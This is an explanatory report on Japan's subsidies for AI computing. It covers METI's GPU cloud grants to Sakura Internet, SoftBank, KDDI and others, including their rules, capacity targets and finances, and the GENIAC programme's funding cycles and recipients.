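# Japan's subsidies for AI computing: METI's GPU cloud grants and the GENIAC programme

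## Why Japan subsidises AI computing, and who is in charge

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) pays part of the cost of computing for artificial intelligence. One scheme subsidises companies that install AI computing hardware in Japan and rent it out to developers. Another, GENIAC (the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge), helps AI developers pay for computing. In June 2026 METI made a much larger commitment, to Noetra, a company that SoftBank and other Japanese firms founded to build a national AI model for robots. The commitment is worth up to 1 trillion yen, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state agency under METI, runs the calls for applications and pays out the money.

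### What the money buys

Most of this spending goes directly or indirectly towards graphics processing units (GPUs). Chip makers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, which takes a vast number of simple calculations done at the same time. Training a neural network is largely the same kind of work, and engineers train the biggest models by running thousands of GPUs side by side for weeks. Few companies can afford to own that many. A GPU cloud is a service that rents them out over the internet.

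Many of the customers want to make a foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses by its developers or others. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind.

METI measures computing capacity in EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). It defines the measure in its policy on the stable supply of cloud programs, *インターネットその他の高度情報通信ネットワークを通じて電子計算機（入出力装置を含む。）を他人の情報処理の用に供するシステムに用いるプログラムに係る安定供給確保を図るための取組方針* (2023), which it revised in February 2024 and which also contains its main argument for the GPU cloud grants. The ministry counts theoretical peak speed, the speed chips would reach if they never had to wait for data; real training runs are much slower. It counts at half precision, where each number takes up 16 bits. It excludes gains from sparsity (skipping calculations that involve a zero), which some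 chip makers include in their advertised speeds.

By this measure, an Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training AI in 2023 and 2024, provides just under a thousandth of an EFLOPS. The official target was a cumulative 60 EFLOPS for building generative AI by the end of fiscal year 2027 (March 2028), according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024). That would take roughly 60,000 H100s.

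### The security argument

METI bases its case for the GPU cloud grants first on ordinary cloud computing and brings in AI late. The ministry is concerned with what it calls basic clouds, which rent out servers, networks and tools for building software rather than finished applications such as email. A cloud program is the software that determines what a cloud service can do. In a basic cloud, it controls the underlying hardware and data centres.

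Basic cloud services are becoming essential and are hard to replace. In its policy document, METI expects them to spread from office systems into companies' core systems, government systems and the control of electricity, gas, logistics and finance. Customers cannot easily swap one supplier's programs for another's because the programs depend on one another, testing a replacement is expensive, and some of the programs are not on the market.

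Another reason for the subsidies is Japan's dependence on cloud services supplied from abroad. Firms with a business base in Japan hold about 30% of the domestic market for basic clouds and sell almost nothing overseas. Firms without one supply the other 70% from abroad. Under METI's definition, a firm with a business base in Japan must have its main sites for developing the programs and running the clouds there. The definition has no ownership requirement.

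The domestic share is also falling, which METI attributes partly to economies of scale. The cost per user drops as a cloud grows, so the largest companies can invest more and pull further ahead. Three American firms and one Chinese firm hold about 70% of the world market. METI also puts some of the blame on how Japanese customers and vendors did business. Customers ordered custom-made systems and had vendors compete on price. The vendors charged for labour and earned thin margins, which left them little money to develop standard services.

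According to this argument, domestic firms may withdraw if the trend continues, leaving Japan with no industry able to develop basic cloud programs and wholly dependent on foreign services, including for the management of critical data. METI warns that a service delivered over the network from abroad could stop, halting its users' business, or that someone could gain improper access to information in circumstances that Japan cannot directly control. By fiscal year 2027, the ministry wants firms with a base in Japan to be able to keep supplying basic clouds. It expects those firms to work with leading foreign companies and does not aim for self-sufficiency.

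The dependence on foreign providers looks real, although METI gives no source for the 30% share and no earlier figure to compare it with. METI has a weaker case that a falling share would lead domestic firms to withdraw. It cites a forecast that the domestic market would grow from 777.7 billion yen in fiscal 2020 to about 1.3 trillion yen in fiscal 2024. If domestic firms had 30% of the market at the start, their share could drop to 18% without reducing their sales. METI's best reply is that scale matters, because a firm with steady sales still falls behind if its rivals invest several times as much. METI writes little about the dangers themselves and cites no case of a foreign provider cutting off Japanese customers. The grants are therefore best understood as insurance against an event that METI considers possible and very damaging, though it gives no probability.

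AI became a substantial part of the ministry's reasoning in April 2024, when the ministry approved five companies' plans for GPU clouds. METI's *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024) repeats the 30% figure and adds that generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, could take over creative work that earlier AI could not do. The ministry argues that a constraint on the supply of generative AI services could therefore have an enormous impact on the country, and that Japan should have its own computing to develop them.

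This worry is different from the one about data, because a company could keep all its records on a server in Osaka and still be in trouble if the foreign model it relied on became unavailable. GPUs in Japan would only partly solve that problem, since somebody would also need a good enough model to run on them. The grants also leave Japan dependent on foreign chips, because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI GPUs, is American. But a GPU already installed in Japan keeps working if exports stop, whereas a service run from abroad can stop the same day.

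### The industrial argument

METI also has industrial reasons for the subsidies, which would hold even if no foreign supplier ever cut off access. In May 2024, Minister Ken Saito called domestic computing for generative AI extremely important for both economic security and industrial competitiveness, according to METI's record of his press conference.

The industrial reasons for the subsidies are about growth, skills and a shrinking workforce. In *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026), which announces GENIAC's fourth round, METI compares generative AI to the internet, expects it to help with labour shortages, and concludes that Japan must strengthen its ability to develop the technology as competition intensifies abroad. The labour shortage is a large part of the reasoning. In its July slides, *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026), METI estimates that a lack of workers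 in essential services could cost the economy up to 76 trillion yen. Trade is another reason, because Japan pays more to foreign suppliers of digital services than it earns from such services abroad. Slides from the national research institute AIST (2025) put this "digital deficit" at 6.7 trillion yen for 2024.

At an event in May 2025, Takuya Watanabe, the METI official who presented GENIAC to companies that year, said that Japan should take part in developing generative AI rather than remain merely a "user" of it (METI 2026).

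In *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), a briefing for a government working group on AI and semiconductors, Cabinet Office and METI officials describe a shift away from competition over scale, in which developers train on ever more text from the web. They argue that the advantage now lies with whoever can combine AI with data and know-how from factories, warehouses, hospitals and building sites, and that Japan might win because it has plenty of both. Terakawa, a METI planning official, explained in March 2026 why the ministry supports chips, computing, models and data together. In his account in JIPDEC's *令和8年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2026), AI services generate data as they are used, the data improve the models, and better services raise demand for computing and chips.

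The two arguments overlap, since METI's security document also contains many concerns about skilled people leaving for foreign companies. But they set different tests for a subsidy. Under the security argument, a GPU cloud is worth having if it is in Japan and run by people there, even when a foreign one is cheaper. The industrial argument depends on whether Japanese developers learn to build useful models, and it matters much less whose machines they use. GENIAC's first round in 2024 followed the industrial argument. Slides from AIST show that the eligible cost was the use of Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, two of the American services that the GPU cloud grants are meant to make Japan less dependent on.

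### Two routes for the money

The two schemes also have different legal and budgetary bases. The GPU cloud grants come under the Economic Security Promotion Act, a 2022 law that lets the government support the supply of goods and programs the country depends on. The government first designates "specified critical products", which include cloud programs. The responsible ministry publishes a policy for each product, and the one for cloud programs is the document discussed above. A company then draws up a supply plan explaining how it will help secure the supply, and METI decides whether to approve it.

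METI offers support for two kinds of plan. The first is to develop basic cloud software that domestic firms lack, such as programs that automatically add or remove computing power as customers need it. The second is to install advanced computers and let other people use them. GPU clouds qualify indirectly as the second kind, because the Act covers programs and METI treats the computers as the equipment on which developers produce those programs.

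After METI approves a plan, the company must apply to NEDO for the subsidy. NEDO examines the application, decides on the payment and inspects the work afterwards. It keeps a dedicated fund for supply security, separate from its other accounts. The company reports to METI every year, and if METI orders changes to the plan or revokes its approval, NEDO can require the company to pay money back. The Act also lets the state take its own measures if no private firm is likely to do the work, but METI must first show that the supply would otherwise be hard to secure.

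GENIAC does not require a supply plan. According to METI's announcement of the fourth round, the ministry pays for GENIAC's computing support through an existing NEDO research programme on post-5G communications infrastructure (the post-5G project). Despite its name, the project finances language models. NEDO issues an open call, selects projects and subsidises what the developers spend on computing. In its policy document, METI lists the post-5G project among separate measures that did not address the supply of basic cloud programs, though it wants to pursue them together.

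| | GPU cloud grants | GENIAC computing support |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Economic Security Promotion Act | NEDO's post-5G research project |
| Who decides | METI approves each company's supply plan; NEDO then decides on the payment | METI sets the programme; NEDO runs the call and announces the selected projects |
| Who pays | NEDO, from its supply-security fund | NEDO, from the post-5G project |
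| Who receives | Companies that install GPUs in Japan and rent them out | Companies and other organisations that develop AI models |

In its July 2026 slides, METI presents computing infrastructure, GENIAC and the national model for robots as parts of one structure. The infrastructure is at the bottom and the general model is above it. GENIAC supports more specialised models, data sets and applications.

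### The people responsible

The METI minister has the final say on supply plans, and three people have held the post since the grants of spring 2024. Ken Saito was minister at that time and announced the decision to support SoftBank's plan on 10 May. Yoji Muto succeeded him in October 2024, as the nuclear industry association JAIF reported. Ryosei Akazawa took over on 21 October 2025. His official profile, METI's *Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry*, also lists him as minister in charge of industrial competitiveness, so both of the ministry's arguments fall within his duties. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi kept him in the post when she reshuffled her cabinet on 17 September 2026, according to News On Japan's *Takaichi Reshuffles Cabinet To Steady Markets And Party*. He was still minister on 19 November, when 日本時事新聞 published the profile *赤澤亮正経産相はどんな人か* (2026).

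Under the minister, METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau runs the work. In April 2024 the Software and Information Service Industry Strategy Office, in the bureau's IT Industry Division, was in charge of the GPU cloud approvals. By 2025 that division had an AI Industry Strategy Office, with Watanabe as its director. He opened GENIAC's third round in July 2025, and METI's *GENIAC 3rd Cohort Kicks Off, Advancing Japan’s Generative AI Ecosystem* (2025) quotes him on pursuing "frontier AI toward the AGI era". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across most tasks. Japanese ministries usually move their officials every two or three years, so somebody else may have his job by now. The AI Industry Strategy Office was still in charge of GENIAC when METI announced the fourth round in June 2026.

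A separate department at NEDO handles the supply-security work, a condition METI set when it gave the agency the task. METI also checks NEDO's business plans and budgets for this work.

Other ministers have a say in the wider policy, but METI has the power to approve plans for cloud programs. Kimi Onoda stayed on as economic security minister in the September reshuffle (Sim, 2026, *Japan PM projects stability with Cabinet reshuffle but remains ‘on thin ice’*), and News On Japan lists AI among the duties of Minoru Kiuchi, the economy minister. The minister for AI strategy and the METI minister both belong to the working group on AI and semiconductors, according to a membership list that the education ministry, MEXT (2026), circulated in February. The list also includes the head of operations at the AI company Sakana AI and the head of the chip maker Rapidus.

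## The 2024 subsidies for GPU clouds: Sakura Internet, KDDI, SoftBank and others

In April and May 2024 METI approved six plans for GPU clouds and offered them up to 114.6 billion yen in subsidies. It approved five of the plans in April, with subsidies of up to 72.5 billion yen in total, and SoftBank's in May. The largest award went to Sakura Internet (styled SAKURA internet), a hosting company in Osaka.

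| Recipient | Business | Approved in 2024 | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | Web hosting and cloud | 15 April | 50.1 |
| SoftBank | Telecoms | 10 May | 42.1 |
| KDDI | Telecoms | 19 April | 10.24 |
| Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | GPU rental | 19 April | 7.70 |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | AI start-up and partner | 19 April | 2.56 |
| GMO Internet Group | Web hosting | 15 April | 1.93 |

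METI had already approved a few cloud plans in 2023, starting with the University of Tokyo's in April, followed by Sakura's in June, SoftBank's in July and Xeureka's in November. Sakura's June award was worth up to 6.8 billion yen, and the company received another approval in February 2024. METI's list of approved supply plans runs to April 2025, and the last cloud plan on it is SoftBank's from May 2024.

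### The rules of the February 2024 call

METI took applications for three weeks in February 2024, and only for AI computers. According to its notes for applicants, a company could meet the size requirement by promising either at least 0.75 EFLOPS (about 760 Nvidia H100s) by the first half of fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, or at least 7.5 EFLOPS (about 7,600 H100s) by the end of fiscal 2027. A company planning less than 7.5 EFLOPS therefore had to meet the earlier deadline.

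Applicants also had to project at least 100 users in their plans, manage the service mainly from Japan, and charge less than the market price for comparable computers so that start-ups could afford them. METI preferred plans that served developers outside the applicant's corporate group. Without this preference, companies like SoftBank could have used public money to equip their own AI laboratories. Under METI's policy for cloud programs, the service has to run for at least three years after installation, a short period that METI chose because computing technology changes quickly.

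Universities, public research bodies and companies with up to 2,000 employees could receive up to half of their eligible costs, and larger companies up to a third. Eligible costs included construction, computers, maintenance, staff and electricity, but not anything the applicant had ordered before METI approved the plan.

METI also capped the eligible cost at 7.7 billion yen per EFLOPS. According to METI's *Q&A（クラウドプログラム）* (2024), the maximum subsidy is the capped cost multiplied by the subsidy rate, so a smaller company could get at most 3.85 billion yen per EFLOPS and a large one about 2.57 billion. The cap comes to about 7.6 million yen per H100, or nearly 50,000 dollars at the exchange rate of the time. That figure includes the GPU's share of the servers, building and running costs.

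Applicants in early 2024 could not know how fast unannounced chips would be, so METI told them to count each one as a multiple of a current chip: 150% if the maker would announce it by the end of 2024, 200% for 2025, 250% for 2026 and 300% for 2027. For example, a company planning to buy 1,000 chips that would appear in 2027, with the H100 as its current chip, could count them as about 3 EFLOPS. This would raise its cost ceiling from 7.6 billion yen to almost 23 billion. Without this rule, the ceiling would have discouraged companies from waiting for better and more expensive chips. But the rule also meant that some of the capacity METI approved was a guess about future products.

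### What the awards imply

METI publishes each plan only in outline, but one can use the rules to calculate the smallest plan that could have qualified for each subsidy. Sakura's plan is the easiest to check. TrendForce's *Japan's Sakura AI GPU Procurement Reportedly Increases Fivefold* (2024) describes a plan to spend about 100 billion yen on some 8,000 GPUs, with 16.9 EFLOPS, between April 2024 and December 2027. Half of that cost is about 50 billion yen, in line with the award. The plan costs 5.9 billion yen per EFLOPS, well under the cap.

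KDDI is a large company, so the subsidy can cover at most a third of its eligible costs. Its 10.24 billion yen subsidy therefore implies eligible costs of at least 30.7 billion yen. With eligible costs capped at 7.7 billion yen per EFLOPS, that requires a capacity of at least about 4 EFLOPS.

GMO Internet Group planned to buy 10 billion yen of servers with Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *Update to Notice Regarding Acquisition of Fixed Assets (GPU Servers)* (2024). A third of that would be 3.3 billion yen, but METI offered only 1.93 billion. This is what a large company would get under the cap for the minimum of 0.75 EFLOPS (0.75 × 7.7 ÷ 3). GMO probably qualified at or near that minimum, and the cap reduced its subsidy from 33% of its planned spending to about 19%.

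The next table repeats the calculation for every plan, assuming that SoftBank, KDDI and GMO received a third and the others received half. For RUTILEA, the cap alone would give 0.66 EFLOPS, so the entry requirement of 0.75 applies instead.

| Recipient | Implied eligible cost (billion yen) | Minimum capacity (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 100.2 | 13.0 |
| SoftBank | 126.3 | 16.4 |
| KDDI | 30.7 | 4.0 |
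| Highreso | 15.4 | 2.0 |
| RUTILEA | 5.1 | 0.75 |
| GMO Internet Group | 5.8 | 0.75 |

The minimums add up to about 37 EFLOPS, or 41 if Sakura's own figure of 16.9 replaces its minimum. Minister Saito said in May 2024 that he expected the approvals to meet the target of 60 EFLOPS by the end of fiscal 2027. Either the companies promised much more than the minimum, or METI was also counting other machines.

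### What the companies have built

Sakura publishes the most detail. According to its annual results presentation, SAKURA internet's *2026年3月期期末 決算説明資料* (2026), the company had spent 52.1 billion yen on AI services by March 2026, out of a planned 113 billion that includes its 2023 plan. It had installed about 2,840 H100s, 1,072 H200s and 1,500 B200s. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and the B200 is a little over twice as fast. Together the GPUs provide roughly 7 EFLOPS, compared with the 18.9 that Sakura planned to have by March 2028.

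The price of a given amount of computing hardly changed in two years. Including servers and other equipment, Sakura paid nearly 6 million yen for each of its first 2,000 H100s and about 12 million yen for each B200 it added in February 2026, and the B200 is only a little over twice as fast.

In the same presentation, Sakura puts its total METI support at up to 57.5 billion yen. SAKURA internet's *SAKURA no REPORT 2025* (2026) gives 56.5 billion, which is exactly half of 113 billion. Neither figure is the amount Sakura has received. The best evidence of that amount is its annual securities report of June 2026. In the year to March 2026, Sakura deducted 14.3 billion yen, mostly or entirely subsidies, from the recorded cost of new equipment. It spent about 27.5 billion yen on AI services that year, so the deduction is close to the half that METI promised.

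The other companies' progress is harder to measure in EFLOPS. According to Highreso (2026), the company opened data centres in Takamatsu in December 2024, in Genkai in August 2025 and in Ayagawa in March 2026. The Takamatsu site is the one in its METI plan, and the other two are in closed schools. GMO planned to start its service around December 2024.

KDDI took longer to settle on a site. In June 2024 it announced talks with the server maker Supermicro, Sharp and the data company Datasection about what it called the largest AI data centre in Asia (KDDI, 2024). In April 2025 it agreed to buy Sharp's old plant in Sakai, near Osaka. The business school IMD lists the Sakai centre as a project with HPE and Nvidia technology, due to open in early 2026.

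Sakura's 7 EFLOPS is about 12% of the national target. The other recipients would have to supply most of the remaining 53 EFLOPS, and the minimums in the table above fall far short of that. The target therefore looks difficult to reach by March 2028, although it could be easier if SoftBank's plan is much larger than its minimum.

### Sakura's bad year

Demand was strong at first. Sakura had planned to buy its first 2,000 GPUs by March 2025, but TrendForce reported that the company would finish by June 2024 because orders were far above expectations.

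Then one large generative AI project ended, although Sakura had expected it to continue. SAKURA internet's *Notice Regarding Revision of Earnings Forecast* (2025), published in July, cut the company's forecast of GPU infrastructure sales for fiscal 2025 from 15.8 billion yen to 8.5 billion. Quarterly sales of this service had already fallen from 2.7 billion yen in January to March 2025 to 1.4 billion in April to June.

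Sakura's ordinary profit fell from 4.06 billion yen in fiscal 2024 to 110 million yen in fiscal 2025. (Ordinary profit is a Japanese measure that adds interest and other regular non-operating items to operating profit.) The fiscal 2025 figure includes 617 million yen of subsidy income from METI's cloud program, without which Sakura would have made an ordinary loss of about half a billion yen.

The lost contract is only part of the explanation. GPU infrastructure sales still grew by 20% over the year, to 8.1 billion yen, but Sakura had prepared for almost twice that, and its costs did not fall when it cut its forecast. Total sales rose by 3.9 billion yen while the cost of sales rose by 7.2 billion. In the securities report, Sakura blames depreciation on GPUs, server maintenance, data-centre rent, new staff and the cost of services it resold to other customers. It had also been adjusting its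 prices as competition in AI computing grew. Depreciation would have been higher without the subsidy, because the grant was deducted from the recorded cost of the machines.

SAKURA internet's *第27期中間報告書* (2025) attributes the company's first-half loss to investing ahead of demand, not to a decline in the profitability of the business. Events since then mostly support this explanation. In February 2026 Sakura began supplying about 1,100 B200 GPUs to a large Japanese company, and GPU infrastructure sales nearly doubled from the previous quarter to 3.5 billion yen. But one big customer probably accounts for much of that increase, so Sakura may be exposed to the same kind of loss again.

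SAKURA internet's *Notice Regarding Revision of Earnings Forecast* (2026), issued on 28 July, nearly doubled the company's forecast of ordinary profit for fiscal 2026, from 1.2 billion yen to 2.3 billion. The company credited heavy use of its GPUs and faster delivery to customers. Some of the improvement has less to do with demand: electricity cost less than expected, Sakura postponed some expenses, and it will spread some development costs over several years instead of charging them at once.

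Sakura now expects operating profit of 2.2 billion yen in the first half and 2.5 billion for the whole year, which leaves 0.3 billion for the second half. Its April forecast implied 0.85 billion for the second half, so the increase in the annual forecast comes entirely from the first half. The lower second-half forecast doesn't necessarily mean weaker demand, because the company plans to reinvest part of its gains.

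In April Sakura was still waiting to see how the market developed before buying more equipment, and in June it had not decided what to buy next. On 28 July its board approved 26 billion yen for servers with Nvidia's Rubin chips and other equipment, according to Sakura's notice of the investment. Sakura expects delivery in January 2027 and will pay mainly with bank loans. It has not set a date for starting service. The notice does not mention the METI subsidy, but the June securities report lists subsidies among the ways Sakura intends to fund its next GPUs.

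### Sharing GPUs

Three of the recipients were already considering how to spread demand before Sakura's forecast fell. KDDI, Sakura and Highreso signed a basic agreement on 11 April 2025 to explore using one another's GPUs and introducing customers to one another (SAKURA internet, 2025). Under such an arrangement, a company whose machines were full could place a customer on another's.

Their services suit different customers. KDDI intended to install Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 at Sakai, a system for training models with trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns). Sakura rents out GPUs for generative AI under the name Koukaryoku, and Highreso's GPUSOROBAN competes on price. In October 2025 Sakura started the Japan GPU Alliance, in which partners resell one another's services.

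Sharing helps when one company has idle machines and another has too many orders, but it would help much less if demand fell everywhere at once. The companies' announcement focused on rapidly rising demand, yet three and a half months later Sakura almost halved its forecast for GPU infrastructure sales. The agreement may still have helped Sakura find new customers, but no figures show how much business has passed between the three companies.

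METI also planned a study group in which the first five recipients and the research institute AIST would work on technical problems and ways to expand the business.

### Dependence on imported chips

One objection is that a cloud built on Nvidia chips replaces one foreign dependence with another. Sakura has chosen Nvidia for every generation it has announced, from the H100 to Rubin, and GMO and KDDI also chose Nvidia. METI's application form used the H100 as its example of how to fill in the section on chips. According to TrendForce, Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, asked Nvidia's chief executive in December 2023 to supply Japan with as many GPUs as possible, which suggests that Japan's supply was not secure.

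METI did not require the hardware to be Japanese. Its Q&A allows companies with a base in Japan to apply even if they work with foreign firms or receive support from them, subject to a review of the plan. Applicants had to confirm that no foreign law affecting them or their suppliers currently threatened the supply. This protects against known legal problems, but not against restrictions that could come later, such as an American export restriction.

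The GPUs already in Sakura's data centre in Hokkaido would keep working if Nvidia stopped selling to Japan, but Japanese developers would gradually fall behind competitors with newer chips. METI considered the technology fast-moving enough to justify a three-year service requirement, and Sakura will have bought four kinds of Nvidia GPU in about three years. Sakura also reports long delivery times for some equipment as a business risk, so supply can be a problem even without a political dispute.

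The objection is therefore right that the subsidies don't make Japan independent, but it is weaker against the more modest aim of keeping services running through a crisis. Japan would need a competitive chip of its own to end the dependence. In January 2025, Sakura signed a basic agreement on domestic AI infrastructure with the AI company Preferred Networks and the chip maker Rapidus, but its large orders since then have still been for Nvidia products.

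### Who pays if demand is weak

Another worry is that the state takes on the risk of a bad investment, because METI pays part of the cost of a GPU whether or not anybody rents it. Sakura says the subsidy let it invest on a scale it could not have managed alone. METI also paid six groups of companies to enter the same market at the same time and required them to charge below-market prices. This helps AI developers, but it may have contributed to the price competition that hurt Sakura. Global Trade Alert's *Japan* (2024) classes four of the grants as "certainly harmful", its label for measures that discriminate against foreign commercial interests.

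The companies still bear most of the risk. Large ones pay at least two thirds of the cost and smaller ones at least half, and all must keep the service running for three years. Sakura raised about 18 billion yen by issuing shares in June 2024 and had 35.8 billion yen of loans and lease debts by March 2026. Its profit for the year fell by 93%.

The state's financial risk also grows only as companies buy equipment. When Sakura's sales were disappointing, it could delay buying its next GPUs, and the grant for them remained unspent. A company needs METI's approval to start a service later than planned or to reduce its capacity, but it can extend the plan by up to six months by notifying the ministry. Weak demand is therefore more likely to leave Japan short of its 60 EFLOPS than to leave the state paying for many empty data centres.

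## GENIAC: computing support for Japanese AI developers

Under GENIAC, METI and NEDO have selected 69 projects for help with computing costs since February 2024, in four rounds called cycles. Most projects last about six months. The money goes to the developer, who can spend it on a foreign cloud.

### From application to final report

NEDO took applications for the fourth cycle from 27 January to 19 March 2026. Under its guide for applicants, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026), companies and universities could apply, alone or in groups, if they had a research base in Japan and enough money for their own share of the costs. In the third cycle, Japanese subsidiaries of foreign companies could apply if they committed to developing models in Japan for the long term, according to NEDO's guide for that round, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領*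 (2025).

METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau reviews the applications and then NEDO reviews them, with advice from outside experts. A NEDO committee makes the final choice. The reviewers want a new idea, an ambitious numerical target such as a benchmark score, a team experienced in using many GPUs, and a realistic plan for obtaining them. In the fourth cycle, applicants earned extra points for testing their model with a customer during the project, and more if the customer was abroad. NEDO also favoured companies that promised pay rises or held government certificates for supporting working parents. The meetings are closed, but NEDO publishes the reviewers' names and tells unsuccessful applicants why it rejected them.

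NEDO pays half of a large company's eligible costs and two thirds of a smaller one's. It set no ceiling for any single project in the fourth cycle. Large companies can claim for computing and for data preparation that they outsource, while smaller ones can also claim for supplies, other outsourcing and some travel. Recipients cannot claim for computing they contracted before NEDO confirms the grant, which it planned to do in late July 2026.

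METI accepts projects that train a model from scratch, continue the basic training of an existing model (including a foreign one), or fine-tune a Japanese model, which means adjusting it with a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning a foreign model does not qualify on its own. The grant can also cover computing for a trial with customers if the developer lets them use the model for free.

Developers in the fourth cycle don't have to release their models, code or data, but they must share what know-how they can disclose through blog posts or talks, and report what a trial achieved for the customer. In a February 2024 call, NEDO gave special weight to openness, including the release of models and code, but didn't require it either. The newer approach suits companies that train on confidential records, but it gives other Japanese developers less to build on.

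Recipients' obligations last much longer than the project. They must report to NEDO every year for five years on their efforts to turn the results into a business, and NEDO can ask for some or all of the grant back if they make a profit. Fourth-cycle recipients must also protect their most important technology by limiting who can see it and paying the employees with access well enough to keep them.

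### The four cycles

| Cycle | Development period | Projects | NEDO's budget for the call | Some recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to August 2024 | 9 or 10 | 1 billion yen for the February 2024 call | Preferred Networks, ABEJA, Turing, Kotoba Technologies |
| 2 | October 2024 to April 2025 | 20 | – | Preferred Networks, Woven by Toyota, Ricoh, Stockmark |
| 3 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | Up to 10 billion yen | Rakuten, Nomura Research Institute, Ricoh, Turing |
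| 4 | July 2026 to January 2027 (planned) | 16 | About 10 billion yen | Sakana AI, Preferred Networks, ABEJA, KDDI, Mercari |

The number of projects in the first cycle is calculated from METI's total for the first three cycles, given as 53 in slides from November 2025. The third cycle had 24, according to NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*. The second had 20 recipients at first. One of them, alt Inc., appears in METI's *Unleashing Japan's Generative AI Development capabilities* but not among the 19 that presented results in June 2025. The first cycle therefore had nine projects if METI still counts alt, or ten if it does not.

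GENIAC's early funding came from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2023. That budget included 29 billion yen for developers' computing and for data-sharing trials, according to slides by Suginoo, a METI official. If NEDO spent its full budget in the later cycles, the average grant rose from about 420 million yen in the third cycle to 625 million in the fourth. But the terms for small companies have become less generous. METI lists a fixed-amount subsidy for them in the first cycle, whereas they now have to pay a third of the cost themselves.

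### From general language models to single industries

METI says the first cycle was meant to build developers' basic strength, and the later ones to develop models with practical use in mind. Preferred Networks, which has taken part in all four cycles, has made a similar shift. It first trained a general language model with 100 billion parameters. In the second cycle it planned a smaller model that would be cheaper to run, and in the third a lightweight model that interprets images for autonomous devices. In its current project, the company is using real measurements to correct Matlantis, its model for finding new materials. It wants Matlantis to reproduce experimental results such as melting points at least twice as accurately.

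Developers were already specialising by the second cycle, working on models for drug discovery, anime, food and tourism, according to comments that METI (2024) published from the opening event. The third cycle added surgery, building sites and the programs that control factory machines. METI classes only one of the fourth cycle's 16 projects, Sakana AI's, under language. Sakana is building a model that can carry out tasks and suits Japanese institutions and customs, starting from an open model to keep costs down. ABEJA is developing an agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps) to diagnose faults in cars and suggest repairs. KDDI's model will analyse drone footage for inspections and disaster response. Mercari, which runs a marketplace for second-hand goods, is training a model on records of more than 4 billion listed items to improve its search.

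METI now calls the main scheme the Domain-Specific Model Development Program and has added separate support for robots. In May, METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026) announced the first two projects for models that directly control machines such as self-driving vehicles and drones. NEDO (2026) took applications for a second round from 18 May to 16 June. Recipients now include Turing, which develops self-driving cars, the robot maker Telexistence and Hitachi Construction Machinery.

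Under METI's plan for the 2026 calls, the robot grants cover machinery and labour as well as computing. Projects can run for up to three years and must include a test in a real workplace or on a real road. METI also wants robotics to serve economic security by making Japan both autonomous and indispensable to other countries. Japan has a better chance of becoming indispensable in robots than in chatbots because its large industrial robot manufacturers can supply data and customers.

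### Data, customers and prizes

Developers of robot models need recordings of physical work, and few are available on the web. METI therefore pays companies to create data sets. Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Yaskawa and Fanuc, three rival robot makers, are jointly recording about 5,000 hours of manual work in factories, with data on touch, sight and movement. Another project is putting robots in 35 homes, including some in Toyota's experimental Woven City, to record about 7,000 hours of their movements.

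Under METI's plan for these grants, the state pays the full cost of building a data set, normally up to 1.5 billion yen per project. Recipients have to offer the data widely to model developers. They can remove names and set conditions, but they must always offer the data to the national model project that Noetra now runs. The data therefore provides more of the public benefit than the models, which recipients of the computing grants can keep private.

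A smaller scheme pays for methods of making company data "AI-ready", which means organising, labelling and checking it so that AI can use it. NEDO covers the whole cost, up to 500 million yen per project under METI's plan. METI chose nine themes in May 2026, and their recipients include Hitachi and Stockmark. Recipients must publish their methods in enough detail for others to copy, but can keep the data private.

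GENIAC also runs a community, with an online discussion group, seminars and events that match developers with customers. The consultancy BCG helps manage it. In September 2026 METI held separate briefings for investors and for companies that might use the models.

GENIAC has also run a contest for applications of AI, the GENIAC-PRIZE, since 2025. In its first year it offered 800 million yen in prizes, according to METI (2025), and more than 200 companies entered, according to NEDO's *GENIAC-PRIZE* (2026). Daikin, an air-conditioner maker, and Fairy Devices won the manufacturing category with an agent that helps workers when no expert is available. The 2026 contest offers 600 million yen for ways to ease labour shortages in essential services. A separate contest gives students computing worth up to about 400 million yen to develop models for robots and other machines. NEDO will announce the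 results in late March 2027.

### What the developers have built

METI's strongest claim about GENIAC's results is that a 100-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch in the first cycle, performed better in Japanese than OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The description fits Preferred Networks' model, but METI does not name the developer or the test, or give any scores. The claim is plausible because a team that trains mainly for Japanese can do well on Japanese tests even if its model is weaker overall. But it is more than two years old, so it is of little use in judging how Japanese models compare with foreign ones today.

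Two developers in the second cycle, Kotoba Technologies and Karakuri, carried their work from one cycle to the next and moved closer to a product. Kotoba worked on speech models in the first cycle and simultaneous interpretation in the second. By July 2025 it was still developing a real-time model for seven languages and testing it through an iPhone app. Karakuri, which makes customer-support software, used the second cycle to build an agent that operates a computer through its screen. It then set out to add speech, because many customers still telephone. Neither company gave figures for accuracy or sales at the third cycle's opening event.

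For the second cycle, Preferred Networks planned a 30-billion-parameter "mixture of experts" model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, and expected to cut running costs by more than 90%. At the results conference in June 2025, the company won an award for practical use and Woven by Toyota won the award for the best model, as METI (2025) reported. The participating companies chose the winners by vote. They were well placed to judge one another's work, but a vote is not a substitute for testing the models against foreign ones on the same tasks.

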